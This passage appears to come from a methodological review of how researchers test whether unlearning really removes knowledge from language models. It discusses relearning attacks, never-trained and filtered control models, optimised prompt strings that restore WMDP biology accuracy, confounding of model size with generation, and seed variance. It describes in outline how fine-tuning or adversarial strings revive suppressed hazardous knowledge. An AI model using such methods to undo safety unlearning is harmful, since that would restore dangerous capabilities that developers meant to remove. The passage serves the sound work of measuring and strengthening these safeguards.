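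| Relearning steps | Held-out answers recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 of 60 | 5% |
| 600 | 8 of 60 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 9 of 60 | 15% |

Before unlearning, the main model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered 76% of the whole forget set correctly. If it knew these three subjects as well as the set overall, it started with about 46 of the 60 answers, and the longest attack brought back about a fifth of them. With only 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval for 9 correct answers runs from about 8% to 26%, so the difference between 600 and 1,000 steps means little.

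Some of the nine answers may be guesses rather than recovered knowledge. Singh and colleagues ask about each fact in several wordings and count it as remembered if the model answers any of them correctly. Some of the wordings follow other questions with their answers. This makes hidden knowledge harder to miss, but it also gives a model that has stopped saying "No idea" many chances to guess correctly. Attacking a model that had never learned this history would show how many correct answers guessing can produce, but no such version of Llama is available because Llama learned the history in pretraining.

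They also trained the model on part of a single subject, using 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 Salem questions. It then correctly answered 0 of the remaining 18, 1 of the remaining 15 and 1 of the remaining 10. Questions about the same trials are more likely to share information, so the low scores are encouraging. But one correct answer in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 40%.

Attack data unrelated to the forgotten material can give clearer evidence when recovery is large. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned models on 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the five subjects. Accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2% to 51% for a model unlearned by gradient difference, and from 0% to 3% for one unlearned by JensUn. The general-knowledge questions can't have taught the first model half of the forgotten answers.

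However, *BLUR* (2025) found that even fine-tuning on *lorem ipsum*, a mock-Latin filler text that contains no facts about any forget set, slightly raised the scores of unlearned models. The score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so a damaged model could have scored higher just by becoming more fluent, without recovering any knowledge.

### Models that never saw the forget set

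A never-trained control measures these other sources of improvement directly. It is a comparable model that was never trained on the forget set, and it receives the same attack as the unlearned model. Any improvement in the control must come from the attack and from abilities it already had.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. One of its forget sets contained 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, close to the level of a model retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the retained pictures alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for the more vulnerable methods but stayed at about 50% for the retrained model. The retained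 pictures therefore couldn't have taught a model to recognise the forgotten ones, so the unlearned models must have kept information about them.

The test needed unusual pictures because a retrained model already recognises almost every typical aeroplane, which leaves almost no room for a gain. A language test would have the same problem if it were full of facts that a model could work out from general knowledge.

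When Siddiqui and colleagues added up to 100 of the forgotten aeroplane pictures to the attack data, the retrained model improved slightly on the others through new learning. They therefore call an unlearned model resistant if, after the attack, it is no more accurate on the forget set than the retrained model. The strong recovery did not occur with every unlearning method, and memorised pictures may behave differently from facts in a language model.

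Invented facts make the same control practical for language models. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the TOFU answers they had unlearned, and fine-tuned a model retrained without those answers in the same way. The retrained model improved more slowly than the unlearned ones. Among the unlearned models, those treated with the paper's own method, DareU, improved more slowly than those treated with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know". All the models saw the answers during the attack, so only improvement beyond the retrained model's is a sign of surviving knowledge.

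An unlearned model can also gain less from an attack than a retrained control does. *UNO* (2025) reports that, after a short attack, every unlearned generator of handwritten digits produced fewer images of the forgotten digit than a retrained model did. But for some generators of celebrity portraits, the attack restored the forgotten feature more readily than it taught that feature to a retrained model. Each result came from one attack and 128 generated images, so small differences could be chance.

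A gain below the control's means that unlearning made the material harder to learn. The knowledge may still be there, because some methods are designed to slow fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful text. After they searched widely for attack settings, their held-out attack brought the protected model to about the same accuracy as the original model after fine-tuning.

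### Filtered language models as controls

For knowledge learned in pretraining, a never-trained control requires pretraining another model without the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance*, giving their filtered models the same architecture and number of training tokens as their unfiltered model. They also applied circuit breaking, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction, to the unfiltered model. When they fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken model quickly regained its knowledge of biological threats, but the filtered models did not improve. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had therefore revived knowledge that circuit breaking had left in place.

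Filtered models are imperfect controls because no filter catches everything. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. An article that used only one of the terms, or described the same organism in other words, could remain in the training data. The control may therefore know some of the target facts and relearn them quickly under attack. Subtracting its gain from the unlearned model's gain would then underestimate how much old knowledge the attack recovered.

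Filtering too much causes the opposite error. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose a broad filter, which also removed harmless biology. A control model trained without that background may learn the hazardous facts more slowly than a model that lacks only those facts. The control's gain would then be too small, and the comparison would overstate how much knowledge the unlearned model recovered.

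Either error could vary with model size. If larger models retain more from the few documents a filter misses, the same filter will leave larger controls with more of the knowledge it was meant to remove. *Deep Ignorance* filtered models of only one size, so it can't show whether this happens. *DETER* filtered models of four sizes and reports token counts relative to filtering, which is one way to apply the control across sizes.

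### Can the evaluation itself supply the answers?

Zhili Feng, Yixuan Even Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that attacks often put information into a model that is then counted as recovered. They tested fine-tuning on Phi-1.5, which had never learned about TOFU's 200 authors because it was released before TOFU existed. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on other questions from the set improved significantly.

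Phi-1.5 is a control here because it was never trained on the tested facts, and its improvement shows that a held-out test doesn't always exclude new learning. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious patterns shared by the two sets of questions. Practice with the multiple-choice format could also contribute, as could shared facts, unless the researchers kept all ten questions about an author on the same side of the split. None of these would be recovery, and a larger model might exploit them better.

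Deeb and Roger made a similar check with their random birthdays by running the held-out attack on a model that had never learned any of them. The highest accuracy it reached was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Some of that excess probably comes from reporting the best of many results. Their other datasets consist of real facts, so the independence of T and V in those is a matter of judgement.

Feng and colleagues also examine an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens to place before every question. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, such a string brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% on WMDP's biology questions. Choosing among four options takes two bits of information, so answering 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

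1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

The string's 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, can carry about 1,500 bits (100 × log₂ 32,000). In principle, that is enough to encode every answer the model got right, but it is weak evidence that the string does so. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions to search for the string, which left little opportunity to encode the answers to the rest.

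Feng and colleagues therefore tried to inject answers on purpose. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used seven questions to optimise a string on that model. Placing the string before the test questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so there was no removed knowledge to recover. The string may have carried answers, or it may have helped the model use biology it already knew. Optimising a string on the original model would help distinguish between these explanations.

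Injection can't explain every large recovery. Feng and colleagues cite another result from Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned an RMU model on five samples of retained text. The model's biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had before unlearning. Five unrelated samples could hardly have taught it hundreds of answers.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers measure how much information an attack can inject, and give each attack a fixed information budget. This would expose extreme cases, such as an attack that includes all the answers. But the number of bits doesn't show whether the information is relevant to the test. The answers to the 628 multiple-choice questions in Deeb and Roger's attack contain 1,256 bits, four times as many as the answers to the 157 test questions. If the facts in the two sets are independent,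 none of those bits helps the model answer the test questions. An equal budget also doesn't make the comparison fair across model sizes, because a larger model may learn more from the same bits.

Another recommendation is to test for leaks in several formats, which helps catch gains that come only from choosing answer letters. With one optimised string, accuracy was 53.9% when the researchers scored answer letters but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. But a fact that the attack taught the model could also appear in every format, so agreement between formats doesn't establish that the attack recovered old knowledge.

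Feng and colleagues also suggest tests of memorisation. One measure, the adversarial compression ratio, is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A high ratio suggests that the information came from the model, because the prompt is too short to supply much of it. For biology answers from Zephyr-7B, the median ratio was 2.50 before unlearning and 1.25 after RMU. Measuring the ratio requires no fine-tuning, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a low ratio is inconclusive. A larger model may also need shorter prompts for text it has never seen, so comparing sizes would again require controls.

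### Subtracting what the control learned

Suppose the experimenter in the invented example also has a never-trained control of each size. Both controls start at 30% because general knowledge lets them rule out a few wrong options. Both receive the same attack, with the same text and number of tokens.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, before and after the attack | 30%, 45% | 30%, 55% |
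| Gain of the unlearned model | 15 points | 25 points |
| Control, before and after the attack | 30%, 35% | 30%, 45% |
| Gain of the control | 5 points | 15 points |
| Gain beyond the control | 10 points | 10 points |

Subtracting each control's gain removes the larger model's ten-point lead in raw gain. The larger model's control also gained ten points more than the smaller model's control, so faster learning accounts for the whole difference.

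A single control can't reveal this, because subtracting the same number from both gains doesn't change the difference between them. Subtracting the smaller control's 5 points would leave gains of 10 and 20 points, and subtracting the larger control's 15 would leave 0 and 10, so the gap is ten points in both cases.

The corrected result is less precise than the raw one because each corrected gain depends on four scores. On a test of 1,273 questions, the difference between the two corrected gains would have a standard error of about 3.8 points if the errors were independent. A measured difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of about seven points in either direction.

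Subtraction can also hide recovery when the control learns a lot. Suppose that an attack restores a proportion s of the facts and would teach a never-trained model a proportion t. If it teaches the unlearned model the same proportion of the facts it hasn't restored, that model ends up knowing s + (1 − s) × t. Subtracting the control's t leaves

s × (1 − t).

If s is 40% for both models on an open-ended test, and t is 10% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger, the corrected gains are 36 and 20 points. The larger model seems to have recovered much less, although both recovered the same share. Dividing each corrected gain by 1 − t removes this discrepancy if the assumption holds. It is safer to compare the models early in the attack, while the controls have learned little.

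A held-out attack should keep t small. If the controls don't improve on V at any size, experimenters have nothing to subtract and avoid the noise that subtracting would add. Deeb and Roger's birthday check is a test of this kind. But a larger model may notice patterns in the questions that a smaller one misses, so experimenters need to repeat the check at every size they compare.

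## Can the effect of size be separated from that of generation?

Larger models are often newer, so when the compared models come from different releases, a trend with parameter count may come from changes in data and design between those releases. This is true even if the attack is well controlled.

### A line through mixed models

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* relates recovery to size using OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. Meta released OPT in May 2022, Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The smallest model is also the oldest, and across the four, the logarithm of parameter count correlates with release date at about 0.7. OPT also has a different architecture from the Llama models, and Llama 3.1's training corpus was more than seven times as large as Llama 2's. If a line is fitted to recovery against size for these four models, any effect of these other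 differences is counted as an effect of size.

Release date fits one of the main results nearly as well as size. For Harry Potter under GA+KL, the relative increase has a correlation of −0.96 with size and about −0.88 with release date.

The three Llama models allow a more direct comparison. Llama-2-13B is from the same generation as Llama-2-7B and has almost twice as many parameters. Llama-3.1-8B is from a later generation and is close to Llama-2-7B in size. The table shows how much higher each of these two models scored than Llama-2-7B on the original prompts after unlearning.

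| Test | Llama-2-13B (larger, same generation) | Llama-3.1-8B (similar size, newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, GA+KL | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |
| Politicians, GA+KL | 13.7 points | 14.0 points |
| Politicians, WHP | 24.3 points | 32.0 points |

Recovery increased at least as much with a change of generation at similar size as with a near-doubling of size within one generation. The Harry Potter results under WHP show the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence because Shah, Hu and Le obtained that Llama-2-7B already unlearned and unlearned the other models themselves. The newer model's advantage also depends on the prompt. With authority prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than Llama-2-13B on Harry Potter but lower on politicians.

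Parameter count does not mean the same thing in every generation. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.3 billion more parameters than Llama-2-7B, but roughly 60% of the increase comes from its larger vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

### How little four models can show

The usual test of a correlation r across n models calculates

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compares t with the values expected by chance. The fewer the models, the stronger the correlation must be to pass.

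| Number of models | Correlation needed at the 5% level, two-sided |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

With four models, if size and recovery are unrelated and the usual assumptions hold, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so the p-value is 1 minus the absolute correlation. The −0.96 for Harry Potter under GA+KL therefore has a p-value of 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, while the +0.87 for politicians under WHP has a p-value of 0.13. An approximate 95% confidence interval for that +0.87 runs from −0.56 to almost 1, so the data are compatible with a moderate trend in the opposite direction.

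Shah, Hu and Le report these p-values and call the three results that miss the 5% level suggestive. But the fourth is also fragile. They tested four correlations, and the standard Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a correlation of almost 0.99. Without OPT-2.7B, the correlation among the three Llama models is about −0.73, and with only three models it would need a magnitude above 0.99 to reach the 5% level. A test on four models would miss most real effects, so these results don't show that size has no effect.

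### Why many prompts can't replace many models

The same paper also fits a regression that predicts whether a response is factual. It uses 28,800 responses from four base models, each given 1,200 prompts on each of two subjects in three conditions: before unlearning, after WHP and after GA+KL. The coefficient for the logarithm of model size is +0.42, with a standard error of 0.02.

That standard error describes uncertainty about these four models only. Thousands of responses from Llama-2-13B can give a precise estimate of its recall, but anything unusual about its training data or tuning affects them all. The paper groups the data by base prompt so that versions of one prompt don't appear in both the training and test data for its predictive model. It does not mention clustering standard errors by language model.

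If each model also deviates from the size trend for reasons of its own, the variance of the estimated size effect is approximately

σ_M² / Σ(x_m − x̄)² + sampling error from the prompts,

where σ_M is the standard deviation of those deviations, x_m is the logarithm of model m's size and x̄ is the average. More prompts shrink only the second term. With natural logarithms, the sum for these four sizes is 1.30. Suppose σ_M is 0.12 in log-odds, which is about 2.5 percentage points for a model that scores 30%. The standard error is then about 0.11, more than five times the reported one, and with only four models the coefficient of 0.42 would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Deviations of that size are plausible, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.7 points higher than the larger Llama-2-13B on politicians after WHP.

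The regression also pools responses from before and after unlearning, and its published terms include no interaction between size and unlearning. The coefficient therefore shows that the larger models gave more factual answers overall, but not that they recovered more of what unlearning removed.

Clustering the standard errors by model is right in principle, but the usual method tends to understate uncertainty with only four clusters. A simpler remedy is to calculate one score per model and analyse those four numbers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of automated grading, handles a small number of groups by refitting its regression with Bayesian methods, partly to avoid overconfidence.

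In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in rankings of AI agents. An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold, the software that connects the model to tools. Each benchmark they studied used only two or three scaffolds. They calculated that even infinitely many extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because more tasks can't average out differences between scaffolds.

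### One family, one size or both

Comparing several sizes from one family removes most differences between generations. *DETER* and the Qwen2.5 experiment by Di Gennaro and colleagues both do this. But the larger *DETER* models were also trained on proportionally more tokens, so its trend combines the effects of size and training length. A trend within one family may not hold in others.

Even a comparison of five sizes from one family can leave a wide margin of error in the estimated effect of size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computation needed to correct different faults in Qwen2.5 models. For truthfulness, the computation scaled with model size N as N^−0.05, with a 95% interval for the exponent from −0.39 to 0.22. A model ten times as large could therefore need anywhere from about 60% less computation to about 65% more.

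Another design compares models of similar size from different generations, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This measures the combined effect of everything the developer changed, which may be enough for someone deciding whether to replace one model with the other. It can't show which change mattered or whether the same difference would appear at 70 billion parameters.

A crossed design includes small and large models from each generation. The invented scores below are R, the score after an equally strong attack.

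| Generation | Smaller model | Larger model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Newer | 46% | 64% | 18 points |

A researcher who tested only the older small model and the newer large one would find a 24-point difference and might attribute all of it to size. The full table shows that size adds 10 points in the older generation, and that the newer generation adds 6 points among small models. The remaining 8 points are the interaction, the extra effect of size in the newer generation. When the interaction is large, the effect of size differs too much between generations for a single number to describe it.

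### A regression for the crossed design

With several models in each generation, a researcher can estimate these effects from individual answers. For model m and question i, let p be the probability of a correct answer after the attack. The regression is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁S_m + β₂G_m + β₃(S_m × G_m) + a_m + q_i.

S_m is the logarithm of the model's size minus the average across models, and G_m is 0 for the older generation and 1 for the newer. β₁ is the effect of size in the older generation, β₂ is the difference between generations at average size, and β₃ is the change in the size effect between the older generation and the newer. The random effects a_m and q_i allow for models that score above or below their expected level and for questions that differ in difficulty. Both are drawn from normal distributions whose spread the regression estimates.

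The term a_m keeps the analysis from treating thousands of questions as if they were thousands of models. One model per cell is too few, because four models would fit the four β coefficients exactly and leave no way to estimate how much models vary. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have five roughly matched pairs of base models between about 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. These ten models would leave six degrees of freedom, which is few but enough for a rough estimate.

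This version analyses the final score, R. To study recovery, the researcher would add the answers from before the attack, a variable for the stage of the experiment, and the interactions of that variable with size and generation. The researcher would also correct for multiple-choice guessing, as described earlier.

No regression can separate size from generation if every small model is old and every large one is new. Hardy and colleagues warn that Bayesian methods can still produce an estimate in such cases, but the estimate depends on assumptions instead of data. G_m also combines everything that changed between generations. Alibaba hasn't published the Qwen corpora, so a researcher can't tell whether β₂ reflects more biology papers, more repetition of the same papers or better training methods. With two generations, β₂ also measures the effect of one upgrade, not a general effect of newer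 models.

### Repeating the attack, the unlearning and the pretraining

Pretraining, unlearning and the attack each have their own random seed, so each adds random variation to the results. Repeating only one stage doesn't average out the variation from the stages before it.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, derived a formula for training and unlearning. Adding the attack gives

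variance of the average = V_p / n_p + V_u / (n_p × n_u) + V_a / (n_p × n_u × n_a),

where V_p, V_u and V_a are the variances due to pretraining, unlearning and the attack. There are n_p pretraining runs, n_u unlearning runs for each of them and n_a attacks on each unlearned model. Suppose that the standard deviations are 3 points for pretraining and 2 points for each of the other stages.

| Pretraining runs | Unlearning runs for each | Attacks on each | Standard error of the average |
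|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.8 points |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 points |

Three pretraining runs with one attack each are more informative than a hundred attacks on one model. The researcher in the first row would also see only the variation between attacks and might report a standard error of 1.2 points instead of 3.8.

Lanyon and colleagues measured the first two kinds of variation in image classifiers, using 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds for each. Their corrected version of SSD, an unlearning method, always gives the same result from the same starting model. But when they used it to remove a whole class of images, accuracy on that class varied between starting models with a standard deviation of roughly 21 points. For some other methods, the unlearning seed mattered more than the training seed.

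They also ran a small test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU. Across five training seeds, the results of unlearning by gradient ascent covered nearly the whole possible range. Training was about ten minutes of fine-tuning on the invented biographies, so the test shows nothing about pretraining. They ran unlearning only once on each trained model, so the spread combines chance variation from training and from unlearning.

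Variation between runs can also grow as unlearning continues. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), four runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B began with similar results and then diverged. If a larger model needs more unlearning steps to reach the same operating point, it may also need more repeated runs.

*DETER* repeats the attack but not the pretraining, which leaves its main trend uncertain. Most of the increase in the tokens needed to undo its suppression comes between the models with 224 and 521 million parameters, where the number rises from 0.47 to 1.58 million tokens. Without another pretraining run at those sizes, it is unclear how much of that rise is due to chance.

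van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, give some idea of how much pretraining seeds matter. They studied ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. Models of the same size also agreed only moderately on individual answers (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two runs with equal overall accuracy may therefore know different facts in a small forget set. None of these models underwent unlearning, so the effect on recovery is unknown.

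Variation between pretraining runs matters little to a company about to release a particular model, because an attacker will have only that model. But a general claim about the effect of size requires repeated pretraining, or enough separate models to estimate the same variation.

### Open models for a cleaner test

Pythia, a family of ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, is well suited to isolating the effect of size. Every model trained on the same data for 143,000 steps, so training length doesn't rise with size as it does in *DETER*. A second version of the family used the same corpus with duplicates removed, so researchers could vary size and deduplication independently. Deduplication is one of the changes that often separate generations. *PolyPythias* adds repeated pretraining runs, but only for models up to 410 million parameters. The main drawback is that the smaller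 models score at chance on harder tests, so a study would need to use text loss or invented facts.

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, one for each combination of 1 or 8 billion parameters, 100 or 500 billion training tokens, and a corpus with or without inserted texts. The inserted texts include biographies, book passages and test questions, and each appears between 1 and 256 times. The models trained without them serve as controls at both sizes. Wei and colleagues chose at random which texts to repeat, so the effect of repetition can be separated from how easy a text is to memorise. They recommend the models for research on unlearning.

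The *Hubble* models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus. A newer generation with more training data might therefore know a given passage less well than an older one, even if greater size has the opposite effect. But *Hubble* has only two sizes and one model per combination. Because all eight models use nearly the same architecture, it can test the effect of training length but not of every change between generations.

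OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, allows something closer to a real comparison of generations because the institute publishes the training data as well as the weights. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both include models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers could count how often the forget set appears in each corpus. These four models are too few for the regression, and training length also differs between sizes. But comparing them would show whether differences between generations coincide with differences in exposure to the tested facts.
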